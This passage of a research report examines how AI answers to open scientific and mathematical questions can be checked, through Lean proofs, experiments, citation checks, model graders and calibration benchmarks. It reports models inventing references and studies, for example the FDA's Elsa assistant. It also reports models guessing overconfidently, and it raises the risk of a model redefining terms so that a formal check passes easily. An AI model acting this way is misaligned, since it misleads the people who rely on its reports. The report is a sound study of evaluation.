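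When a system fails to find a proof, the question stays open. The conjecture may be true or false, and Lean's axioms may not be enough to prove or disprove it.

### Does the formal statement match the question?

Lean checks a proof of the statement in the code, which may differ from the statement in the question. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A two-line Lean version is false, though it looks right at first glance, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed. A system asked to prove or disprove it could produce a valid disproof of the Lean statement, which would not disprove Fermat's theorem.

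Such mistakes happen in research. In *h1* (2026), an AI system proved eight open results, two of them only after a correction to the formal statement. Sometimes the original question is unclear. One Erdős problem asks about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several technical meanings. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

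In October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, using an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had been given about 4,000 problems. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the 4,000. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

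A month later, Xena's post reported that of 290 theorems released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Someone who saw that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think that a computer had checked the main result. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

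Software can do part of the comparison. Adamczewski and Bloom used a tool called Comparator, which rejects a proof unless its statement, and every definition that the statement depends on, is identical to the testers' own copy. This stops a model from redefining a term to make the problem easy. Comparator cannot show that the testers' copy matches what the mathematician meant, so Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that a program had translated for the benchmark.

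Human review is easy when Mathlib already has the right definitions, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis, but it can be very hard otherwise. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem of algebra whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made it false.

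Before trying an OEIS conjecture, AlphaProof Nexus had to prove that the formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence. This test would catch a wrong definition, but not a wrong claim about the right sequence. The researchers reviewed the 44 solved conjectures by hand and found no such errors. Adamczewski used all 492 statements without further review and expects that some are wrong. Misstated conjectures are likely to be easier to solve, so the 30% success rate may be a little too high.

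Few regulatory questions have a formal statement to check.

### Testing a prediction in the laboratory

For questions about chemicals and cells, an experiment can do the job of a proof checker. In October 2025, Google and Yale University announced a laboratory test of a prediction by C2S-Scale, a language model trained on data about gene activity in single cells. They wanted a drug that would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where a low level of interferon, an immune signal, was already present. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, and its candidates included silmitasertib, which had no reported link to this effect.

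The researchers tested silmitasertib on a type of human cell absent from the model's training data. They measured antigen presentation, the process by which cells display protein fragments to the immune system. The drug had no effect by itself and a low dose of interferon had a modest one, but together they raised antigen presentation by about 50%.

This is good evidence that silmitasertib has the predicted effect in these cells. As a test of the model, it is one reported success from a screen of more than 4,000 drugs. According to Google's announcement, 10–30% of the drugs the model highlighted were already known from the literature to have such an effect. Those matches can't show whether the model can predict anything new, because that literature may have been in its training data.

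Testing only a model's most promising predictions gives no error rate for the rest, though it is sensible for someone looking for a drug. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 compounds by their risk to the liver, and a laboratory tests the top 20 and finds that 16 of them, or 80%, are harmful. The model has found 80% of all the harmful compounds if only four of the other 980 are harmful, but only 10% if 144 are. The laboratory's results would be the same in both cases, and for a regulator the missed compounds may matter more than the false alarms.

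To estimate how many harmful compounds the model missed, the laboratory has to test a random sample of the compounds that the model ranked as safe. If it tested 100 of the 980 and found none harmful, there could still be about 27 harmful ones among the rest, at the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. The model would then have found only 16 of 43. Estimates of this kind are scarce, partly because a company has little reason to pay for 100 tests that it expects to find nothing.

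Experiments can also give wrong results. If a laboratory test wrongly flags 5% of harmless compounds, a model that correctly predicts that 100 compounds are harmless will appear to be wrong about roughly five of them, and the laboratory has to repeat those tests or use another method. It helps if the staff don't know what the model predicted, since knowing could affect how they read a borderline result.

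Like a Lean proof, an experiment may settle a slightly different question from the one that matters. Testing a compound on cells in a dish can show that it is toxic to liver cells at a certain dose, but not, by itself, how much of it reaches a patient's liver or what happens after years of use. A prediction that a drug is safe for patients therefore needs evidence from patients.

### Checking an answer against its source

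When the answer is in a document, such as a newly adopted regulation, the user can supply the text and ask the model to cite a passage for every claim. The user can then check whether the passages support the claims, and what the model retained from training matters little.

A checker has to establish that the cited document exists, that it contains the passage, and that the passage supports the claim. Software can do most of the checking for the first two, but a person or another model has to judge the third.

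Models that cite from memory often invent sources or get their details wrong. In a 2025 study in JMIR Mental Health, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write six literature reviews on psychiatric disorders. Of the 176 references it gave, 35 (20%) did not exist, and 64 of the 141 real ones (45%) contained errors. It invented 6% of the references on depression, but 28–29% of those on binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which have smaller literatures. Invented references may therefore also be common on new scientific questions, about which little or nothing has been written.

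Web search helps a model find real documents, but the model may still misreport them. In a 2025 Nature Communications paper, Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 medical questions and checked the models' statements against the cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were not supported by the cited source, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. Doctors' independent assessments supported these results.

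OpenAI has released many better models since GPT-4o, so current error rates may be much lower. But even when the error rate per claim is low, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of claims. If 2% of claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

An answer can also mislead when every citation is correct. Suppose a new rule requires importers to register a chemical within 30 days, but a later section exempts anyone who imports less than a tonne a year. A model that tells an importer below that limit to register, and correctly cites the registration requirement, has given the wrong advice. Checking the citation would not reveal the error, so a reviewer also has to look for what the answer left out, which can mean reading the whole rule, and confirm that the cited version is in force.

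### The FDA's assistant, Elsa

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, launched an AI assistant called Elsa for its staff in June 2025. Two days later, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that some employees found Elsa accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers.

Later that month, the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, said that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when working on documents because the system forces it to give citations. Regulatory Focus' *FDA* (2025) reports that Walsh later said this applied only when staff used Elsa with a document library, and that without one it could hallucinate like any other language model.

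Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports that three FDA employees told CNN in July that Elsa had made up studies or misrepresented real ones. One source said anything staff had no time to double-check was unreliable. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* reports that Walsh acknowledged the problem.

Several employees described the problem and the official responsible for the system accepted it, so there is good reason to believe it happened. The accounts don't show how often, and they don't disprove Walsh's narrower claim, since the employees may have been using Elsa without a document library. But that claim still goes too far. Forcing a model to cite real documents can stop it from inventing studies, but Wu and colleagues found that a model can cite a real document that doesn't support its statement.

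Athni (2026) reports in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that the FDA has since replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. Elsa 4.0, released in May 2026, works with a platform that combines more than 40 previously separate FDA systems, so staff no longer have to gather the documents themselves. Athni warns that a mistake in finding or summarising information could now spread through a whole review, and that staff still need to verify the output.

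The reports from 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how accurate Elsa is now. The FDA could measure this by having reviewers compare a random sample of Elsa's claims with the passages it cites. If they checked 300 claims and found support for all of them, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% of its claims were unsupported. The sample would have to be random, because staff who checked only suspicious-looking claims would miss the convincing mistakes.

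## How far can expert or model graders be trusted when no answer is known?

Many scientific questions have no formal statement that a proof checker could check, and no affordable experiment or document settles them. Someone then has to read the model's answer and judge whether it is right. Experts can do this, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask other language models to grade the answers first.

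### Is judging easier than answering?

Model grading assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing it. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve, for example, can be checked in a minute. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search, because a solver has to find a good answer among a vast number of possibilities, while a grader has only one to examine. Some evidence suggests that this holds for language models. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, and found that reasoning models could typically identify their own weak answers.

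The sudoku comparison is limited because a sudoku has exact rules. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the vast majority of open mathematical problems call for a proof of a general statement, not an object that a simple program can test. A grader without an exact test can raise the average quality of the answers it selects, but it can't guarantee that any of them is right. On some tasks, models also seem to be better at producing answers than at checking them, according to research cited in *The Future of Facts* (2026).

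### The UQ study

In August 2025, Nie and colleagues tried model grading on unanswered questions. They began with about 3 million from 80 Stack Exchange forums and kept those that were at least two years old and had many views and votes. Language models then removed questions that seemed unclear or too easy, and human reviewers chose the final 500.

The researchers built their graders from three checks. In the first, a model reads only the answer, guesses the question and compares its guess with the real one, which catches off-topic answers. In the second, a model looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors, and in the third, it judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each check runs three times, and an answer moves on only if it passes every time. For the strictest grader, an answer had to pass with both OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

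Nie and colleagues could not tune these graders on the unsolved questions, so they instead used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark with known answers, and hid the answers from the graders. The table gives each grader's precision, the share of passed answers that were right, and its recall, the share of all right answers that it passed. Recall here is the statistical term and does not mean a model remembering an outcome.

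| Grader | Precision | Right answers passed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple instruction | 13% | 91% | 22% |
| o3, simple instruction | 21% | 78% | 58% |
| o3, three repeated checks | 31% | 34% | 82% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three repeated checks | 40% | 25% | 85% |

The best grader gave the correct verdict on 85% of the 500 answers, but a grader that rejected everything would have scored 87%, because only 65 answers were right. The best grader's precision of 40% is also uncertain, because it passed only 40 answers. The 95% interval runs from about 26% to 55%, and the researchers had picked this grader as the best of more than 20 on the same questions, which tends to inflate the winner's score. Making a grader stricter did not always help. When o3 ran each check five times instead of three, its precision fell to 26%.

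Eight models then answered the unsolved questions. For 144 questions, at least one answer passed a three-check grader. People with relevant expertise, including some of the original askers, were able to check 91 of the 144, and judged the answers to 10 correct. Many of the wrong answers cited references that did not exist, which the grader had missed. The 11% success rate among checked questions is probably too low for the whole group, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so wrong answers were more likely to get a verdict. The true rate for all 144 could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the other 53 were right, to 44%, if all of them were.

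Simple graders also favoured answers from related models. On the substitute set, Gemini overrated its own answers more than those of other models, and OpenAI's models overrated one another's, while Claude overrated every model's answers. The three-check grader built on o3 removed most of this bias.

The graders also could not reliably identify the best model. Nie and colleagues had six graders rank five models, and four of the five came first in at least one ranking. The strongest grader got the order right, but testers working on unsolved questions would have no answer key with which to identify that grader. They also could not safely choose a grader by how well it answers the questions, since o3 was worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at answering them but better at grading answers.

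### Why precision falls when right answers are rare

A grader's precision depends on what share of the answers it grades are right. The best UQ grader passed 16 of the 65 right answers (24.6%) and 24 of the 435 wrong ones (5.5%), so its precision was 40% (16 of 40 passes). If only 10 of the 500 answers were right, as might happen with harder questions, the grader would pass about 2.5 right answers and 27 wrong ones at the same rates, and its precision would drop to about 8%.

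In general, if a share *s* of the answers is right, and the grader passes a fraction *r* of right answers and *f* of wrong ones, its precision is

*rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*)).

If *s* is 2%, a right answer would have to be 49 times as likely to pass as a wrong one for half the passed answers to be right. With the UQ grader, it was 4.5 times as likely. The 8% would be too high if wrong answers to harder questions were more convincing than wrong answers to easier ones.

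The same arithmetic can make a grader look better than it is. *Theoria* (2026) describes a grader that certified 105 of 185 answers to questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam. On a strict count, 96 of the 105 were right, a precision of 91%, but about 77% of all 185 answers were right. The grader certified 68% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones, so it was only about three times as likely to certify a right answer as a wrong one, a lower ratio than the UQ grader's. This comparison depends heavily on the nine certified answers that the strict count treats as wrong and a more lenient count treats as right.

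### Stronger graders in 2026

Graders of mathematical proofs have improved a great deal. *FaithSieve* (2026) tested a grader that supplements GPT-5.4's reading of a proof with formal evidence. The grader accepted 139 of 153 correct Olympiad proofs and 8 of 197 incorrect ones. For university-level proofs, it accepted 121 of 130 correct ones and 6 of 70 incorrect ones. The table applies the graders' pass rates to 500 answers, of which 10 are right.

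| Grader and source of its pass rates | Right answers passed, of 10 | Wrong answers passed, of 490 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best UQ grader, Humanity's Last Exam | 2.5 | 27 | 8% |
| Theoria, cleaned-up version of the same exam | 6.8 | 103 | 6% |
| FaithSieve, university proofs | 9.3 | 42 | 18% |
| FaithSieve, Olympiad proofs | 9.1 | 20 | 31% |

If FaithSieve kept the rates measured on Olympiad problems, experts would have about as many answers to read as with the UQ grader (29 or 30), but nine would be right instead of two or three. Most of the answers that passed would still be wrong. Those rates also come from problems with known solutions, and the drop in performance from Olympiad to university proofs suggests that research questions could be harder to grade.

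The evidence on research-level proofs is encouraging but thin. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a grader that checks a proof one step at a time. In a set of 21 proofs, it caught all 10 invalid ones, including some that three simpler graders had repeatedly accepted. With so few invalid proofs tested, it could still accept up to about 26% of invalid proofs in general. It passed 8 of the 11 valid proofs. It rejected one of the others because it took a definition literally where a human expert had relied on an unstated convention. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that other graders also make this mistake and tend to reject proofs for omitting routine steps.

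Figures are lower for truly open questions. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model grader had already passed the 200 AI-written Erdős solutions, of which only 13 were meaningfully correct. The grader was part of the Google DeepMind agent that wrote the solutions in December 2025. It passed 212 solutions, but people could not definitely mark 12 of them as right or wrong. Of the other 200, 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, which is close to the precision of the UQ graders, but 50 of those 63 solved a misstated or misread version of the problem. The agent used an older model than GPT-5.4, and nobody seems to have repeated the exercise at that scale with the best graders of late 2026.

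In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative to direct grading. They reasoned that a correct solution should contain a method that helps with similar problems, so they showed each proposed solution to a model, asked the model to solve related problems with known answers, and scored the solution by how often the model succeeded. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the AUC for telling right solutions from wrong ones was 0.80, compared with 0.71 when the model graded them directly. The method requires experts to write solvable problems close to the unsolved one. The researchers paid about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions.

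Cost is less of an obstacle for the grading itself. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open-weight graders matched leading models on pass-or-fail verdicts at 1–10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous vote gave higher precision than a majority vote but passed fewer correct proofs.

### Agreement between graders

When there is no answer key, testers often report how well graders agree with one another. The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two graders each reject 90% of answers, choosing at random. They will both reject 81% of the answers and both pass 1%, so they agree on 82% without having read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

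kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two random graders have a kappa of (0.82 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0. If they agreed on 91% of answers, kappa would be 0.5, and with complete agreement it would be 1.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) shows how much agreement between models can differ from agreement between people. Mao tests programs that propose research questions in astronomy and gives them only papers from before a cutoff date. A grader receives each question with summaries of the eight most similar papers published after that date, then decides whether astronomers answered the question, partly addressed it, posed it themselves without resolving it, or ignored it.

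Two human graders and five models labelled the same 90 questions. The humans chose the same label a little over 40% of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 30%, for a kappa of 0.17. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions, for a kappa of 0.60. Each model's kappa with one of the human graders, a professional annotation team, was only 0.21. The two models' kappa with each other was over three times the humans', so measuring only their agreement would have made the labels look more reliable than the human comparison suggests.

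The other human grader was Mao, who is not an astronomer, so two specialists might have agreed more. Mao marked 9 questions as ignored and the professional team marked 24, which suggests they had different standards for what counts as addressing a question. The human graders agreed too little to provide reliable labels, so the study can't show whether the models were wrong. Mao blames the labels themselves and recommends checking that people can apply a set of labels consistently before using it to evaluate a model.

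Models can agree because they share a labelling tendency. The highest kappa in the study, 0.71, was between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, two older models that used the label "answered" only 2 and 4 times in 90, compared with 25 times for GPT-4.1. A more direct test is to give a grader evidence that can't be relevant. When Mao paired questions with papers retrieved for other questions, GPT-4.1 still judged that astronomers had taken up 20% of the questions, down from 74% with the right papers.

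Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding more graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would have been expected. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

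If *k* graders make errors with an average correlation of *c*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Better ways of combining the votes barely helped.

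Using graders from different developers reduces shared errors a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between graders from the same model family and 0.34 between families, and 21 graders were worth about 2.6 independent votes. More capable graders may still share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors stayed correlated when the researchers switched to each developer's more advanced models. High agreement with people does not rule out shared errors. On riddles with known answers, the graders in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (kappas of around 0.8), but still shared about two-thirds of their errors.

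Mao's study also includes a prospective test. On 17 August 2026, Mao froze 200 new questions, 50 from each of four automatic methods, and published digital fingerprints that would reveal any later change. People will label the outcomes using papers from 2027 to 2030, and scoring can begin in 2031. Recall cannot have shaped the questions, but the test still needs a grading scheme that people can apply more consistently than the current one. Mao's plan allows for a revised scheme alongside the original.

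### Consistency checks

Testers can also check whether a model's answers contradict each other, which requires no answer key or grader's opinion. If a model gives a trial an 80% chance of finishing and, when asked separately, a 35% chance of stopping early, the two probabilities add up to 115%, so at least one must be wrong.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns ten such rules into a test. One rule is that rewording a question should not change the forecast. A more demanding rule covers conditional forecasts. If a model gives a drug trial a 50% chance of success and the drug an 80% chance of approval after a successful trial, it should give a 40% chance that both will happen.

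To measure how serious a contradiction is, the researchers calculated how much a trader could be certain of winning by betting against the forecasts. For example, suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election and will buy or sell bets at those odds. A trader sells the forecaster a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the trader makes at least 20 cents whoever wins.

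Models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including the one on conditional forecasts, but weak for others. The study tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the relationship may be different for current ones. The method's advantage is speed, because testers can score forecasts immediately instead of waiting for the events. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 such checks on forecasts about events up to 2028.

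But a model can be consistent and still be wrong. If it gave every cancer trial a 10% chance of finishing and a 90% chance of stopping early, the two probabilities would always add up to 100%, yet about three-quarters of the trials in Fezzi's audit finished. The researchers saw a milder form of this problem when they built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules they had targeted but not on the others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Consistency checks are therefore useful for finding answers to reject or investigate, but training a model to pass them may make them less informative.

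### What experts add

Human experts are still the best judges of most open questions that no external check can settle. They can notice that a proof answers a different question from the one intended, or that an apparently new result was published decades ago. Feng and colleagues spent longer searching for earlier solutions and establishing what each problem meant than checking the mathematics. Their count of meaningful solutions fell substantially after that final investigation, and it fell again after they consulted outside experts.

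Expert grading is hard to scale. First Proof's June batch took thirty expert referees for 39 submissions, and UQ's organisers could not find enough qualified people to check every answer that passed. The DeepMind team could not have read solutions to all 700 problems, so it used its grader. Even then, most of the first-round human graders were not specialists in the relevant area, and they passed only 27 candidates on to specialists.

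Experts also disagree, but how much depends on what they have to decide. In *FormalTCS* (2026), a study of theoretical computer science, independent experts agreed 90% of the time on how to state a theorem in words and 93% of the time on formal proofs. In *GTBench* (2026), experts grading ordinary written proofs in graph theory agreed with each other at kappas of 0.52 to 0.57, and with a model grader at 0.48 to 0.64. Percent agreement and kappa aren't directly comparable, but both studies found much more agreement than Mao's vaguer labels produced. A panel asked whether a particular step follows, or whether a cited experiment used the relevant dose, is likely to agree more than one asked whether an answer is good.

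How well a model grader agrees with humans also depends on which humans are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. A claim that a model grader "agrees with humans" is therefore of little use unless it specifies who they were.

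Model graders can save experts time by pointing to possible errors, but experts still have to check these, since accepting every objection would lead them to reject sound work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) counted false alarms on papers without planted errors. Most systems had a false-alarm rate below 10%, but the leading ones did much worse on mathematics, with 30% of their mathematical objections to astrophysics papers and 67% of those to machine-learning papers clearly false.

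A sensible approach is to have a model screen the answers and experts grade those that pass. The experts should also grade a random sample of those that fail, to estimate how many correct answers the model rejects. At least two experts should grade each answer separately before discussing it, since discussion can hide how much they disagreed. They should not know which model wrote the answer or whether it passed the screening.

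## Does a model know when it does not know?

If a model's confidence tracked its accuracy on new questions, users could act on its confident answers and refer the rest to experts, instead of grading every answer. Models misreport their own training cutoffs, which is a bad sign, but they might still be able to distinguish good predictions from bad ones.

### Predicting new experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real experiments. Specialists wrote 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers that first appeared online after 31 March 2025. Each question describes an experiment's set-up and measurements and asks for the result. About 40% of the questions are multiple-choice, and 28% ask for a number, which must fall within a range set by an expert. The rest ask for a written prediction, which a language model grades against an expert's checklist.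 Writing and checking the questions took 7,380 hours of expert time and cost $336,000.

The researchers tested 15 models with web search turned off. A separate group of experts, about three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own fields. The models and experts also rated each question from 1 to 5 on several scales, including their confidence in the answer and how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment.

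The models answered 14–26% of the questions correctly, and the experts about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone, which have three or four options, would score roughly 10–13% overall if each had one correct option. In an April 2026 copy of Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with 25.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 23.1%. GPT-5.2 scored 20.6%, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B came last with 14.7%.

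The leaderboard lists no model released in 2026, so it is weak evidence about current models. Testing those models on the same questions would not help much, because the papers may be in their training data. Even Claude Opus 4.5 has a cutoff of August 2025, five months after the earliest date for the papers, though its low score suggests it had memorized few of the results.

The models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro rated its confidence at 4 or 5 on almost every question, and was right on 25% of those it rated 4 and 26% of those it rated 5. Claude Opus 4.5 was right less often on questions it rated 5 (17%) than on those it rated 4 (28%). With useful background from earlier studies, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average, but confidence stayed roughly the same.

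The table compares the experts with GPT-5.2, whose ratings were more informative than most. "Predictability" is the feasibility rating. Each cell gives the share of correct answers and the number of questions with that rating. The GPT-5.2 figures are averages over three runs.

| Rating | Experts, confidence | Experts, predictability | GPT-5.2, confidence | GPT-5.2, predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
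| 1 | 12% of 50 | 3% of 65 | n/a | n/a |
| 2 | 13% of 96 | 6% of 135 | 8% of 83 | 9% of 64 |
| 3 | 17% of 92 | 12% of 49 | 0% of 1 | 16% of 31 |
| 4 | 29% of 147 | 27% of 107 | 24% of 318 | 23% of 301 |
| 5 | 30% of 20 | 76% of 49 | n/a | 34% of about 9 |

Sehwag and colleagues emphasise that the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% with their ratings of predictability, while the models' stayed near 20% whatever their ratings. The experts' accuracy rose much less with their confidence, from 12% to 30%. The 80% is for answers given with the background information, when the experts got 39 of the 49 most predictable questions right. Without it they got 37 right, a score with a 95% interval of about 62% to 85%.

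An AUC calculated from these figures measures how well each rating separates right answers from wrong ones. For confidence, the AUC is 0.62 for the experts and about 0.58 for GPT-5.2. For predictability, it is 0.83 for the experts and about 0.57 for GPT-5.2. The experts were therefore only slightly better than GPT-5.2 at judging their own answers, but much better at recognising which experiments had predictable results.

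### Answering some questions and referring the rest

In selective answering, a system answers only the questions that pass a threshold, such as a confidence rating of 4, and refers the rest to a person. Testers measure the share of questions it answers, called coverage, and its error rate on those questions. If the ratings are informative, the error rate falls as the threshold rises.

The next table applies this to the SciPredict results without background information. The last row uses the experts' ratings to decide which of Claude's answers to accept.

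| Answers from | Predictability rated by | Error on all questions | Rated 4 or 5: coverage, error | Rated 5: coverage, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Experts | 80% | 39%, 58% | 12%, 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 46%, 74% | 7%, 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Experts | 77% | 39%, 66% | 12%, 52% |

Claude's own ratings barely helped predict its accuracy. Dropping the questions it rated lowest, more than half of the total, reduced its error rate by about 3 percentage points. The answers it rated highest were less accurate than average, though there were only about 28 of them. The experts' ratings were a better guide to Claude's accuracy. A laboratory could therefore ask an expert which experiments are predictable before asking a model to predict them, but Claude was still wrong on about half of the questions that the experts considered most predictable.

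The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. If referring a question to an expert costs $50 and acting on a wrong answer costs $1,000, a user should accept only answers with less than a 5% chance of being wrong. No row in the table has an error rate close to that low.

Showing that a threshold is strict enough also takes many questions. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, a tester needs about 60 accepted answers with no mistakes. If the system accepts one answer in ten, the test needs about 600 questions, more than SciPredict has.

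### Guessing at facts

Models can also decline to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 3,000 factual questions in fields such as health, law and engineering, none of them multiple choice. One measure, the hallucination rate, is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it did not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calculates it as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25%.

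The rates for leading models in autumn 2026 ranged from 4% to 59%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported the highest rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, and also ranked that model second for factual accuracy.

The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, guessed about as often. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, which is about 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly.

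A model with a high guessing rate can still be wrong on few of the questions it attempts. Fable was wrong on only about 13%, leaving aside partial answers. A more cautious model could be wrong even less often. If it knew the answers to half the questions and guessed on 4% of the others, it would answer 52% of the questions and be wrong on about 4% of those. A model can also have a low guessing rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest guessing rate, at 8%.

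Guessing rates can change quickly between models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. It later rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, perhaps partly because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, adding new questions and removing those that had become too easy.

These results concern known facts, which a model can often recall from its training data. The result of a new experiment is not in that data, so the model has to predict it by reasoning, and its confidence should depend on how reliable that reasoning is. A model could be very good at declining obscure legal questions it cannot answer and still be overconfident in its predictions about a new compound.

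### Questions that the data cannot answer

Scientists also ask models to analyse data, and sometimes the right response is that the data are insufficient to answer the question. *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, April 2026) tests whether models recognise such cases. Its program invents a research project, fills folders with realistic data files and writes questions about them. Because the program created the data, it can establish which questions are answerable.

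For example, one question asks for the median amount of glucose left after fermentation in runs at a certain temperature and acidity on a certain date. It can't be answered if no run meets all three conditions, or if the glucose variable isn't numerical.

The researchers gave five models 500 questions and tools for reading and analysing the files. The best, GPT-5.4, got 44.8% right. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each identified 80–83% of the unanswerable questions, and when they called a question unanswerable, they were right at a similar rate. The three open-weight models were usually right when they declined to answer, but they often answered unanswerable questions.

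GPT-5.4's accuracy on the answerable questions must have been below 44.8%, because it scored much higher than that on the unanswerable ones. Even if it had recognised every unanswerable question, users could not have trusted its answers to the rest.

Bentham and Srikumar say their idea of an unanswerable question is narrower than the uncertainty in real science. A model with the right tools can search the files and find that a measurement is missing, but it has no comparable way to check whether the result of an experiment nobody has run can be predicted.

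### What recalibration repairs

Testers can correct, or recalibrate, a model's stated confidence if they know how often it has been right before. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 200 answers and 120 of them are right. Recalibration replaces the 90% with 60%, which improves the Brier score on those answers from 0.33 to 0.24. The new figure matches the model's accuracy, but every answer gets the same 60%, so testers still can't tell which 80 are wrong.

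The usual recalibration methods keep answers in the same order of confidence or merge neighbouring levels, so they cannot make a model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For Gemini 3 Pro on SciPredict, recalibration would turn confidence ratings of 4 and 5 into probabilities of about 25% and 26%. Users would see that they should not rely on the answers, but would have almost no basis for choosing between them. Recalibration is more useful for forecasts like DeepSeek's in the cancer-trial audit, which ranked trials better than chance but mostly gave probabilities of 0% or 100%.

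Recalibration can also fail because of leakage. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to many past trials and is right on 90% of them, partly because it remembers the outcomes. The tester sees nothing to correct. But if the model also gives 90% confidence to new trials and is right on only 65% of them, its confidence will mislead users. Testers therefore need to recalibrate on questions whose answers the model could not have seen, and repeat the process when the developer replaces the model.

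### Conformal prediction

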